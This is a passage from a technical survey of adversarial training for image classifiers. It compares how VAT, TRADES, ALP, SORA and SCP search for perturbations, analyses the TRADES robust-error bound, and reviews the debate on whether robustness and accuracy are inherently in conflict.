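The chain rule shows the difference between the two searches. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels at x', and let y be the label written as a vector, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradients with respect to x' are:

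label loss: Jᵀ(p' − y)

KL gap: Jᵀ(p' − p)

At the clean input, p' equals p, so the second gradient is zero. The first is generally nonzero unless the network gives the correct class a probability of 1.

### Power iteration in VAT

Because the first-order term is zero, Miyato and colleagues expand the gap to second order in the perturbation r:

KL(p(x)‖p(x + r)) ≈ ½ · rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the gap with respect to r, taken at r = 0. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which H stretches it. Among all r of L2 length ε, the expression is largest when r points along u, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ₁, so VAT needs u. The expression's value there is ½ε²λ₁.

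For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns, and computing its eigenvectors directly takes time proportional to the cube of that number. Power iteration takes much less computation. It starts from a random vector d of length 1 and repeatedly replaces it with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of d along u more than any other part, so d turns towards u unless d started exactly perpendicular to u.

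VAT never builds H either. The product Hd is the rate at which the gradient of the gap changes as the input moves from x in the direction d, and a finite difference approximates it:

Hd ≈ (gradient at r = ξd − gradient at r = 0) / ξ

The gradient at r = 0 is zero, so a single gradient at x + ξd is enough. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶ in all their experiments. With one iteration, the whole search consists of drawing d, computing the gradient g of the gap at x + ξd, and setting

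r = ε · g/‖g‖₂

The weight update then treats the perturbation r as a constant. Miyato and colleagues ignore its dependence on the weights because differentiating through the search for r takes a lot of computation and makes the training gradient noisier.

A logistic model with two inputs and weights (3, 1) shows the steps. Suppose it gives each class a probability of 0.5 at x, and the L2 budget is 0.1. H is then 0.25 times the outer product of the weights with themselves, with rows (2.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). Starting from d = (0, 1), one multiplication gives (0.75, 0.25), which rescales to (0.949, 0.316), exactly the direction of the weights. The perturbation is (0.095, 0.032), which moves the logit by 0.316 and produces a KL of 0.0124.

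One iteration is exact here because H has only one nonzero eigenvalue. For small perturbations, the logits change by Jr, and substituting this into the second-order approximation of KL gives H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. The middle matrix maps any equal shift of all the logits to zero, so its rank, and therefore the rank of H, is at most the number of classes minus one. On CIFAR-10, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues can be nonzero. The first multiplication by H removes every part of d outside those nine directions, and later ones turn d toward the direction with the largest eigenvalue.

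Miyato and colleagues tested whether more power iterations help. With labels for 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since the standard deviations across repeated runs were between 0.16 and 0.38 points. They inferred that λ₁ was much larger than the second eigenvalue in their networks, and warned that other datasets and models might need more iterations. The low rank of H doesn't establish this gap, because nine eigenvalues could still be similar in size. Test error would also barely change if training didn't need the exact top direction.

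### Random perturbations as a control

Miyato and colleagues ran VAT with no power iterations to find out what the search contributes. This version, called random perturbation training, applies the same KL penalty at a random point at distance ε from x.

The second-order formula predicts that random perturbations give a very weak penalty. Averaged over random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the KL is ½ε² times the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by 3,072. At most nine eigenvalues are nonzero and none exceeds λ₁, so the average is at most 9/3,072, or about 0.3%, of the KL along u.

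Random perturbations still helped somewhat in the experiments. With all the labels on MNIST, test error fell from 1.11% without a penalty to 0.84% with random perturbations and 0.64% with VAT. With only 100 labels, the error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with VAT. On CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labels and a smaller network than in the iteration test, it was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with VAT.

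VAT's advantage could come from steadier gradients, since random perturbations change much more from one update to the next. On MNIST, the relative noise in the penalty's gradient was up to three times as large with random perturbations as with VAT. To test this explanation, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations per update, which cuts the noise to about a third, and used the best penalty weight for random perturbation training, α = 7. This still did worse than VAT with one perturbation and α = 1, so lower noise can't be the whole explanation.

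The choice of direction matters even more for robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an earlier method that penalises the change in output under Gaussian noise. The network classified 94.64% of clean images correctly, but only 0.15% under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 0.031.

### Signed gradient steps in TRADES

TRADES avoids the zero gradient at x by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value. It then repeats the PGD update, with the KL gap in place of the cross-entropy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.031, a step size η of 0.007 and ten steps. The noise is only about 3% of the budget, so the gradient is tiny at first, but this doesn't slow the search because a signed step has the same size however small the gradient is. VAT's rescaling of g has the same effect. Five steps in a constant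 direction take a pixel from the centre to the edge of the budget, and the other five can correct the perturbation as the gradient changes.

In the logistic example, suppose the noise raises both inputs slightly. The gradient of the gap then points along (3, 1). Both signs are positive, so the steps end at (0.1, 0.1) under an L∞ budget of 0.1. The logit moves by 0.4 and the KL is 0.0199, compared with 0.316 and 0.0124 for VAT.

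The TRADES perturbation has a larger effect here because it is longer, not because its direction is better. Its L2 length is 0.141, which exceeds VAT's limit. The difference grows with the number of input dimensions. If a linear model had 3,072 weights of equal size, an L∞ step of size ε would move the logit about 55 times as far as an L2 step of length ε, so the same ε can allow very different amounts of perturbation in the two methods.

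Extra steps also do different things in VAT and TRADES. In VAT, more power iterations improve the estimate of a single direction, based on the curvature at x. TRADES computes a new gradient at each new x', so it can keep increasing the gap farther from x, where a quadratic approximation may be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues expected a more exhaustive search to produce a better defence. The VAT experiment with one, two and four iterations doesn't contradict this, because it varied only how accurately VAT estimated the direction at x and measured error on clean images.

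### ALP's search on the label loss

ALP uses ordinary PGD to maximise the cross-entropy on the true label. On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 within an L∞ budget of 0.3; on SVHN, they used ten steps of 3/255 within a budget of 12/255. Because the search maximises cross-entropy rather than the L2 gap between clean and adversarial logits, another x' within the budget may have a much larger gap.

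On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained only with targeted attacks. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack raises it for the correct class. They followed earlier advice that untargeted attacks on ImageNet often just swap two similar dog breeds, which has little bearing on security.

A targeted search can miss an easier mistake. In the cat example, with logits of (2, 1, 0) for cat, dog and horse, an untargeted step weights the gradients of the three logits by (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). It lowers the cat logit and raises the logit for dog, the closest rival, more than the one for horse. With horse as the target, the weights are (−0.67, −0.24, 0.91), so the step lowers the dog logit too. The search could use up its budget without reaching "horse" when a smaller change would have produced "dog". ALP's use of targeted search later counted against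 it as a defence.

### When the two searches choose different inputs

When the network is confident and correct on the clean input, p is close to y, so the two gradients, Jᵀ(p' − y) and Jᵀ(p' − p), are almost equal. For such an input, the label search and the gap search usually move in similar directions once they are away from x. The directions can differ a lot when the clean prediction is undecided or wrong.

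Suppose the logistic model now gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2. With the L∞ budget of 0.1, the logit can move by at most 0.4 in either direction.

| Perturbation | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | KL from clean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Towards the wrong class | 0.144 | 1.94 | 0.0118 |
| Towards the correct class | 0.272 | 1.30 | 0.0138 |

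When the network misclassifies the clean input x, the label search makes the wrong prediction more confident. An exact gap search moves the input towards the correct class, because KL changes faster near the decision boundary, so the network is less wrong at x' than at x. Penalising the gap then discourages a change that would have helped. In TRADES, only the label term on x pushes the prediction towards the correct class, while ALP also has a label term on x' that does the same there.

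The gap search may not find the larger of the two values. If the starting noise in TRADES lowers the logit, the first gradient step lowers it further, and the search ends on the side of the wrong class. VAT has the same ambiguity because r and −r give the same value in its second-order formula, so the random vector d determines which one VAT uses. A search on the label loss doesn't have this problem in the logistic model, since its gradient points the same way wherever the search starts.

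On unlabelled inputs, VAT can only search for the perturbation that maximises the gap between the clean and perturbed outputs. TRADES has labels, so it could instead search for the perturbation that maximises the classification loss.

### The cost of the search

The search accounts for almost all the extra training time. The table shows the number of backward passes per weight update, with ten steps for the multi-step methods. The VAT figure follows Miyato and colleagues, who count k + 2 passes for k power iterations. The ALP figure uses the counting method in *SORA*, and the remaining figures come directly from that paper.

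| Training method | Search | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 1 |
| SORA | One step on the label loss | 2 |
| VAT | One power iteration | 3 |
| PGD adversarial training | Ten steps on the label loss | 11 |
| ALP | Ten steps on the label loss | 11 |
| TRADES | Ten steps on the KL gap | 11 |

These counts slightly understate the compute that ALP and TRADES need, because their final pass covers both the clean and the adversarial images. TRADES also needs twelve forward passes, one more than PGD adversarial training, and *SORA* estimates that its memory use is about three times as high. Still, the choice between a label search and a gap search barely affects training time. The number of steps matters much more, and VAT takes far fewer than the other two.

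This computation is why Kannan and colleagues split each 1,600-image update across many machines when training on ImageNet. Each update had to wait for the slowest machine, because when the machines updated the weights independently, the gradients were out of date and training converged poorly.

### A cheaper search on the label loss

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) saves time by taking a single step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of the label-loss gradient. Training on its output often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the one-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to PGD, sometimes within one pass through the training data. In *SORA*'s experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had an average accuracy of 69.65% under FGSM and 0.01% under ten-step PGD.

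*SORA* attributes part of the problem to the fixed step size. The network can lower its loss at the exact distance where the training step lands and leave it high at shorter distances. SORA, the method, therefore adapts the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient before the step and g' the gradient after it. The method computes

v = sign(g)·g' / ‖g‖₁

and sets the maximum step size to 0.02/(1 − v), with a cap of 2ε. If the loss is linear along the step, g' equals g, v is 1 and the step size takes its largest value. If the loss flattens or turns down, v falls and the next steps become shorter. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and this maximum. The gradient g' costs almost nothing, because the backward pass that updates the weights can also provide it. SORA averages v over earlier batches and applies it to the next one.

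The table shows results for an 18-layer network under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. N-FGSM is an older one-step method that adds more random noise before the step. PathMNIST is a set of medical images.

| Dataset and training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% |
| CIFAR-10, N-FGSM | 79.05% | 43.95% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with ten steps | 79.37% | 46.15% |
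| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 78.45% | 46.50% |
| PathMNIST, SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PathMNIST, N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| ImageNet-100, SORA | 57.26% | 18.56% |
| ImageNet-100, N-FGSM | 49.38% | 15.52% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA uses two backward passes instead of eleven and loses 2.7 points of robust accuracy compared with TRADES. Its adaptive step contributes little there. The step size stayed at its cap after a few early batches, and N-FGSM did equally well without adapting its step size.

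Adapting the step size matters on PathMNIST, where SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without its step-size rule. The comparison with N-FGSM is less one-sided than the table suggests, because each method kept the same settings on every dataset. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. So SORA's main advantage is that it needs less tuning. SORA searches on the label loss, whereas TRADES searches on the gap between clean and adversarial outputs, so these results don't show that TRADES could replace its ten search steps with one.

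### Perturbing along the top Fisher direction

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, criticise the label search, arguing that it often produces "pseudo-attacks", perturbations that raise the loss but leave the predicted class unchanged. This is a weak reason to prefer a gap search, which can also leave the class unchanged. For some inputs, no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class.

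Their main method, SCP, moves the input along the top eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix:

F = Σ pₖ · qₖqₖᵀ, summed over the classes

Here qₖ is the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the pixels. F is the same matrix as H in VAT, so SCP computes the direction that VAT approximates, although Wei and colleagues don't cite VAT. Their appendix derives the limit on F's rank in another way. The probabilities sum to 1, so Σ pₖqₖ = 0, and at most K − 1 of the K gradients can be linearly independent.

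SCP avoids the large matrix by finding the top eigenvector of a K × K matrix with entries √(pᵢpⱼ) · qᵢ·qⱼ and converting it back to pixels. On CIFAR-10, this matrix is 10 × 10, whereas the large one has 3,072 rows. SCP then takes the sign of each component and moves each pixel by ε in that direction, which gives (0.1, 0.1) or its negative in the logistic example. SCP needs a separate gradient for each class, ten on CIFAR-10 and 200 on Tiny-ImageNet, whereas VAT needs one for each power iteration.

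A second method, SPP, takes several signed steps on the sum of the label loss and the KL gap. Both methods train with plain cross-entropy on the clean and perturbed images and have no gap penalty. Wei and colleagues report these results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack, L2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 78.87% | 62.37% |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% |
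| SPP | 81.90% | 70.15% |
| SCP | 82.69% | 70.47% |

The robust accuracies look far higher than those in *SORA* because the test is different. Wei and colleagues trained with a maximum perturbation of 8/255 but ran AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5. SCP's training perturbations had an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the test budget. The results don't show how robust SCP would be to AutoAttack under the usual L∞ budget.

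These results also don't isolate the effect of the search. Wei and colleagues present PGD adversarial training, TRADES and SPP as a comparison of searches that maximise the label loss, the KL divergence, and both together. But TRADES and SPP also differ in their training loss, because TRADES has a gap penalty and no label term on x'. A direct test would keep the TRADES loss and change only how it finds x'.

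SCP did flatten the direction it was built to find. The median top eigenvalue of F was 0.029 after SCP, 0.144 after PGD adversarial training and 0.301 after TRADES. Yet TRADES was more robust than PGD adversarial training in the same experiments, so a small top eigenvalue at the clean input does not reliably indicate robustness across the whole budget. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the 18-layer network reached 24.30% accuracy under AutoAttack with SPP's repeated steps and 23.20% with SCP's single step. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger number of classes makes the top eigenvector harder to estimate, and that repeated steps work better with noisy gradients.

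## What the TRADES bound proves and where it stops

Zhang and colleagues prove their bound for two classes, with the label y equal to −1 or +1. The network outputs a single score f(x), whose sign is the prediction, so f(x)y is positive when the prediction is correct. An input counts towards the natural error if f(x)y ≤ 0, and towards the robust error if some x' within ε of x has f(x')y ≤ 0.

### Splitting the robust error

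If f(x)y ≤ 0, the clean prediction is wrong. The input then also counts towards the robust error, because x itself lies within the budget.

If f(x)y > 0, the clean prediction is correct. The input counts towards the robust error exactly when the score at some permitted x' is zero or has the opposite sign. This is how Zhang and colleagues define being within ε of the decision boundary, so these inputs make up the boundary error. The two cases don't overlap and they cover every robust error. Averaging over the data therefore gives

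R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

where R_rob, R_nat and R_bdy are the robust, natural and boundary errors. The same argument works for any number of classes, because any change from a correct prediction is a mistake. The equation doesn't imply a trade-off, since a classifier could in principle have both a natural and a boundary error of zero.

### The striped example

Zhang and colleagues use an example to show that the two errors can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the classes alternate in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on for ten stripes.

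The Bayes classifier predicts the more likely class at every input, so it has the lowest possible natural error. Here it follows the stripes and has a natural error of 0. But every input is within 0.1 of a stripe of the other class, so the classifier's boundary and robust errors are both 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is 0, and its natural and robust errors are both ½.

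No classifier has a robust error below ½ in this example. Each input x in a negative stripe can be paired with the input x + 0.1 in the positive stripe next to it. For x to be safe from attack, the classifier must predict "negative" everywhere within 0.1 of x, including at x + 0.1, where the true label is positive. At most one input in each pair can therefore be safe, and the pairs cover the whole interval.

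The classifier that minimises the TRADES objective approaches the Bayes classifier as λ grows and the constant classifier as λ approaches 0. The conflict arises because a perturbation of 0.1 can change the true class, while the robust error still uses the original input's label. Critics of the example later focused on this.

### Calibrated losses

Gradient descent can't minimise a count of errors, because the count doesn't change until a prediction flips. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss φ(f(x)y), which changes smoothly or at least has a useful slope. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if minimising it leads to the right predictions.

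Suppose an input is positive with probability η. A score of α then has an average loss of

η · φ(α) + (1 − η) · φ(−α)

Calibration requires that, for every η except ½, the best score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher average loss than the best score overall. A score of zero counts as having the wrong sign.

The hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), gives a simple example. With η = 0.8, a score of 1 has an average loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The best score with the wrong sign is 0, which has an average loss of 1. The wrong prediction therefore adds 0.6 to the average hinge loss, and it also raises the probability of an error by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

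A function called ψ converts extra error into the smallest extra loss that must accompany it. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. For the logistic loss, log₂(1 + exp(−α)), an extra error of 0.6 requires an extra loss of only about 0.28. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that every calibrated loss satisfies

R_nat − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ)

R_φ is the average surrogate loss, and the stars mark the lowest values any classifier can reach. If the surrogate loss is close to its minimum, the natural error must be close to its minimum too.

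### Proving the upper bound

Theorem 3.1 in the TRADES paper adds the boundary error to this result. For any data distribution, any score function f and any λ > 0, it states that

R_rob − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ) + average of [ max over x' within ε of x of φ(f(x)f(x')/λ) ]

The loss φ must be calibrated and non-negative, with φ(0) ≥ 1. Zhang and colleagues prove the theorem in five short steps:

1. Replace R_rob with R_nat + R_bdy, so that the left side becomes (R_nat − R*_nat) + R_bdy.
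2. Bound the part in brackets with the calibration result.
3. Drop the condition that the clean prediction must be correct. R_bdy counts only correctly classified inputs near the boundary, so counting all inputs near the boundary can only increase it.
4. Rewrite "near the boundary" as "some permitted x' has f(x)f(x') ≤ 0". Dividing the product by a positive λ leaves its sign unchanged.
5. Replace the count with φ. Each input near the boundary adds 1 to the count and at least 1 to the penalty, while every other input adds 0 to the count and at least 0 to the penalty.

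The fifth step relies on the condition φ(0) ≥ 1. If φ(0) were 0.5, an attack that moved an input exactly onto the boundary could add a full error to the count but only 0.5 to the penalty.

The conditions as stated are not quite sufficient, because φ(0) ≥ 1 doesn't prevent φ from dropping below 1 at negative values. All four losses that Zhang and colleagues list (hinge, sigmoid, exponential and logistic) avoid this problem because they decrease as their argument grows. Neural networks with continuous scores also avoid it, because the score must pass through zero on the straight line from x to an x' whose score has the opposite sign, and the maximum includes that point. The logistic loss needs a base-2 logarithm, since with a natural logarithm φ(0) is about 0.69.

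The proof uses calibration only in the second step, for the natural error. In the notes accompanying their code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues say the loss in the penalty should also be calibrated, unlike ALP's L2 loss. But the upper bound only requires the penalty to be non-negative, and at least 1 whenever the predicted class can change.

### The matching lower bound

Theorem 3.2 concerns how far one could improve the bound. Choose any excess robust error θ between 0 and 1 and any small tolerance ξ. For a calibrated, non-negative loss that tends to zero for large positive scores, there exist a distribution, a score function and a λ for which R_rob − R*_nat = θ and

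R_φ − R*_φ ≤ ψ(θ − penalty) + ξ

Theorem 3.1 already implies that the left side is at least ψ(θ − penalty), so the two sides are nearly equal. No better bound of this form can hold for every distribution and classifier. But for a particular dataset and network, the bound can be far from the true error.

The proof also uses a very special case. Zhang and colleagues put all the data on two points where "positive" is the better answer and choose a score function that is negative everywhere. This classifier has no boundary error, so all of its excess error is natural error, and its penalty vanishes as λ approaches 0. The theorem therefore shows that the calibration part of the bound can be tight, but gives no example in which the penalty closely matches a positive boundary error.

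### A check on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues also tested the bound on MNIST, using only the digits 1 and 3. They trained a small network with the hinge loss, so that ψ⁻¹ had no effect, and used an L∞ budget of 0.1. An ordinary network made no test errors and had a hinge loss of 0, so they took both minimum values to be zero. They then used 20-step PGD to estimate the worst x' for each test image.

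The table gives the robust error and the differences they reported. The upper bound is the sum of the two.

| λ | Robust error | Upper bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0057 | 0.0124 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.0118 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0131 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0125 | 0.0059 |

The TRADES bound is about twice the robust error it bounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is tight because the differences between the two are very small, but the robust error is just as small. A factor of two is respectable for a bound of this kind, but this result comes from one of the easiest tasks in image classification. On CIFAR-10, where robust error is often around 50%, the same factor would put the bound at about 100%, which any error rate satisfies.

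### From the theorem to the training loss

The theorem concerns averages over the true data distribution and an exact maximum over x'. Training uses a finite sample and an approximate search for x', and a search that misses the worst x' underestimates the penalty. Zhang and colleagues leave the extension to finite samples for future work, apart from a result for linear classifiers in their appendix.

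TRADES also omits ψ⁻¹ from the training objective for simplicity and relies on λ to compensate. The omission changes nothing for the hinge loss, but for the logistic loss ψ⁻¹ behaves like a square root near zero, so an excess loss of 0.01 is compatible with an excess error of about 0.12.

The omission does less damage than these numbers suggest. Because φ is at least 1 on every misclassified input, R_nat ≤ R_φ, and therefore

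R_rob ≤ R_φ + penalty

This simpler bound needs neither ψ⁻¹ nor calibration, but it drops the comparison with R*_nat, the best possible natural error. That comparison matters when the classes overlap and no classifier can bring R_φ close to zero.

PGD adversarial training has a similar guarantee, because its loss at the worst x' also upper-bounds the robust error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this bound may be loose in complex problems, but they don't prove that the TRADES bound is tighter, and either bound can be the tighter one for a given network. Suppose the loss is the hinge loss, λ is 10, and an input with label +1 has a clean score of 3. If the worst x' has a score of −1, the loss is 2 for PGD adversarial training and 1.3 for TRADES. If the worst x' has a score of 2, the loss is 0 for PGD adversarial training and 0.4 for TRADES.

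To handle many classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ(f(x)f(x')/λ) with a loss between two output vectors, multiplied by 1/λ. The bound holds for any positive λ inside φ, but when the weight is outside the loss, a small 1/λ can push the penalty below the boundary error. Whether the bound holds also depends on which loss compares the two outputs.

### Cross-entropy, KL and L2 as bounds

The inequalities below are elementary and do not come from the TRADES paper. Each one concerns how small a gap penalty can be when the predicted class changes between x and x'.

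Cross-entropy has a fixed minimum. With two classes, let q ≥ ½ be the clean probability of the predicted class and q' ≤ ½ its probability on x'. In bits, the cross-entropy is

q · log₂(1/q') + (1 − q) · log₂(1/(1 − q'))

The first logarithm is at least as large as the second because q' ≤ ½, so the sum is smallest when q = ½. It then equals ½ · log₂(1/(q'(1 − q'))). Since q'(1 − q') is at most ¼, the cross-entropy is at least ½ · log₂ 4, or 1 bit.

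The minimum is also 1 bit with more than two classes. If the prediction changes from class a to class b, then b has the largest probability on x', so every other class has a probability of at most ½ and the product of the probabilities of a and b is at most ¼. The clean prediction gives a at least as much probability as b, so all the clean probability on b can be paired with an equal amount on a. By the two-class calculation, each pair averages at least 1 bit. The remaining clean probability is all on classes other than b, where the negative logarithm of the probability on x' is also at least 1 bit.

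If TRADES uses literal cross-entropy, its training loss is an upper bound on the robust error for any number of classes, provided that both terms are in bits, 1/λ is at least 1, and the search finds the true maximum. With natural logarithms, the penalty can be as low as 0.69 when the clean and adversarial predictions differ. Its weight, 1/λ, must then be at least 1.44 to cover the boundary error, so 6 is enough but 1 is not.

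The guarantee can be very loose, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the clean prediction. A network that gives 1,000 classes equal probability has a penalty of about 10 bits even if its output never changes.

KL removes this entropy, and the guarantee goes with it. If a perturbation changes the probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted class changes but KL is only

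0.02 · ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.0008 nats

The cross-entropy for the same change is just over 1 bit. KL is even smaller when the class probabilities are closer to a tie, so no fixed weight can make KL an upper bound on the number of class changes, and the fifth step of the proof fails.

This matters because the KL form is the common one. Zhang and colleagues' released code uses KL in its search for x', as does Torchattacks, an independent library of attacks. That doesn't show which loss the released code uses to update the weights, since KL and cross-entropy lead to the same x'.

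*THAT* (2021), a paper on adversarial training for large datasets, objects to the multi-class loss for a different reason. It argues that the bound is tight only for two classes and becomes "extremely pathological" on ImageNet, because the many improbable classes dominate the value of KL. The bound is indeed loose, at least for cross-entropy, as the 10-bit example illustrates. But the explanation is more plausible for a network that spreads much of its probability over hundreds of unlikely classes than for a confident one, where each improbable class contributes only a tiny difference in probability to the gradient on the logits.

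KL does offer a weaker guarantee if the clean prediction has a clear lead. Let m be the difference between the top two clean probabilities. To change the class, a perturbation must eliminate this lead, so the absolute changes in the probabilities must add up to at least m. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then gives KL ≥ m²/2 in nats. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large given its average, turns this into a bound for any m > 0:

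share of inputs whose class can change ≤ share with a lead below m + (2/m²) · average worst-case KL

The L2 gap has a guarantee of the same kind. With a single score f, the argument is immediate: if |f(x)| is greater than m, the score must move by at least m before its sign can change. With several logits, let m be the lead of the top clean logit over the runner-up. The perturbation must lower the top logit and raise a rival by a combined amount of at least m. The smallest squared L2 distance that achieves this is m²/2, with each of the two logits moving by m/2. Markov's inequality then gives

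share of inputs whose class can change ≤ share with a lead below m + (2/m²) · average worst-case ‖Δz‖²

If 95% of inputs have a lead of at least 4 and the average worst-case squared distance is 0.4, at most 10% of inputs can change class. If the leads are only 1, the same average gives no useful limit.

| Gap measure | Minimum when the class changes | Condition | Value when the outputs are equal |
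|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 bit | None | Entropy of the clean prediction |
| KL | m²/2 nats | Lead of m between the top two clean probabilities | 0 |
| Squared L2 | m²/2 | Lead of m between the top two clean logits | 0 |

ALP came without a theoretical guarantee, as Zhang and colleagues said, but the KL form of TRADES needs the same kind of extra condition as L2 does. ALP's search also maximises the label loss rather than the L2 gap, so the gap it measures can be smaller than the worst-case gap in the formula. The logit shrinkage that Summers and Dinneen found under ALP lowers the penalty without improving this guarantee, because halving all the logits cuts both the squared gap and m² to a quarter and leaves the bound unchanged.

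### Is the trade-off inherent?

The bound holds whether or not accuracy and robustness conflict on real images. The striped example proves only that they can conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had already proved this with a construction closer to real image data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, summarises their construction, in which many features each correlate weakly with the label. A classifier that averages these features is very accurate, but a robust classifier has to ignore them.

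For example, suppose one feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label y on 95% of inputs. Another 100 features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0.3y and variance 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a classifier that uses its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.6 can move every weak feature from a mean of 0.3y to −0.3y, which makes this classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Robustness here lowers natural accuracy by about five points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that Ilyas and colleagues later attributed the conflict between robustness and accuracy on real data to features like the weak ones here, which are predictive but easy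 to disturb.

In an appendix to the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that for certain symmetric, bell-shaped data distributions, including Gaussians, any classifier that splits the data in half must have a share of inputs near its boundary that grows at least in proportion to ε. For a Gaussian with variance 1/(2π) in every direction, that share is at least about 2ε, whatever the number of dimensions. Some boundary error is unavoidable in these cases, but only because the data form a single cloud with no empty space for the boundary.

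Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that standard image datasets have such empty space, because images of different classes are much farther apart than the usual perturbation budgets. If every pair of inputs from different classes is more than 2ε apart, assigning each point to the class of the nearest possible input gives zero natural error and zero boundary error. An input perturbed by up to ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other. The stripes lack this separation. For separated classes, the argument shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but training uses only a sample of each class and may not find it.

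In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues similarly object that the constructions of Tsipras and Zhang rely on perturbations for which no accurate classifier can also be robust. In practice, researchers choose perturbations that people can't notice, so human vision is an example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

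They also reject Nakkiran's explanation, that the networks are too simple to represent a robust and accurate classifier. Deep networks can fit even random labels perfectly, which makes a lack of capacity seem unlikely. This reply is weaker than the first, because fitting arbitrary labels at separate points is easier than giving the right answer throughout the region around every point, including points outside the training set.

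Raghunathan and colleagues instead blame limited data, and show with an example how adding correct data can do harm. Suppose the true rule is linear with weights (1, 0, c), and training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. One training input, (0, 0, 1), sets the third weight to c and leaves the other two at zero. Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (½, ½, c). The first weight has improved, but the second has moved from its correct value of 0 to ½.

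This trade increases the average squared error on new inputs if the second input feature varies much more than the first. With a variance of 10 for the second feature and 1 for the first, the error rises from 1 to 10 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 2.75. With both variances equal to 1, it falls from 1 to ½. A third training input, (1, −1, 0), would determine all the weights and remove the error. More data would therefore remove the conflict in this example, whereas the conflict in the striped example would remain even with infinite data.

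Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the difference in natural error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. They infer that it could disappear with infinite data, but this extrapolates well beyond the size of the dataset, and their exact results are for linear regression without noise.

Pang and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the definition of robust error, which requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the true class or its probability changes, as it does in the stripes. They argue that letting the correct answer vary with x' could reconcile accuracy and robustness. This removes the conflict from the striped example, but it does not help against an attack that changes a network's prediction while the image still clearly shows a cat.

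Recent papers still describe the theory in conflicting ways. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with the best ordinary ones, credits Tsipras and colleagues with showing that the trade-off is inherent and not a product of poor training. That overstates their theorem, which shows only that the trade-off is inherent for certain distributions. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also calls the trade-off inherent, but it then cites theoretical work that casts doubt on this, and it tries to improve clean and robust accuracy together.

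*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) considers the classifier's geometry as well as its average loss, and gives guarantees for finite datasets under suitable assumptions. It builds on a proof that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a nonlocal total variation, a penalty that depends on the data near the decision boundary. This sum has the same structure as the split into natural and boundary error.

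*VanillaBench* reports that the newest robust networks come closer than early ones did to the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, but remain substantially behind, especially on CIFAR-100. This improvement is hard to reconcile with robustness requiring a large, fixed loss of accuracy on these datasets, but we can't tell from it how much of the remaining gap more data or better training could remove.

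## How the label term and the penalty weight set the trade-off

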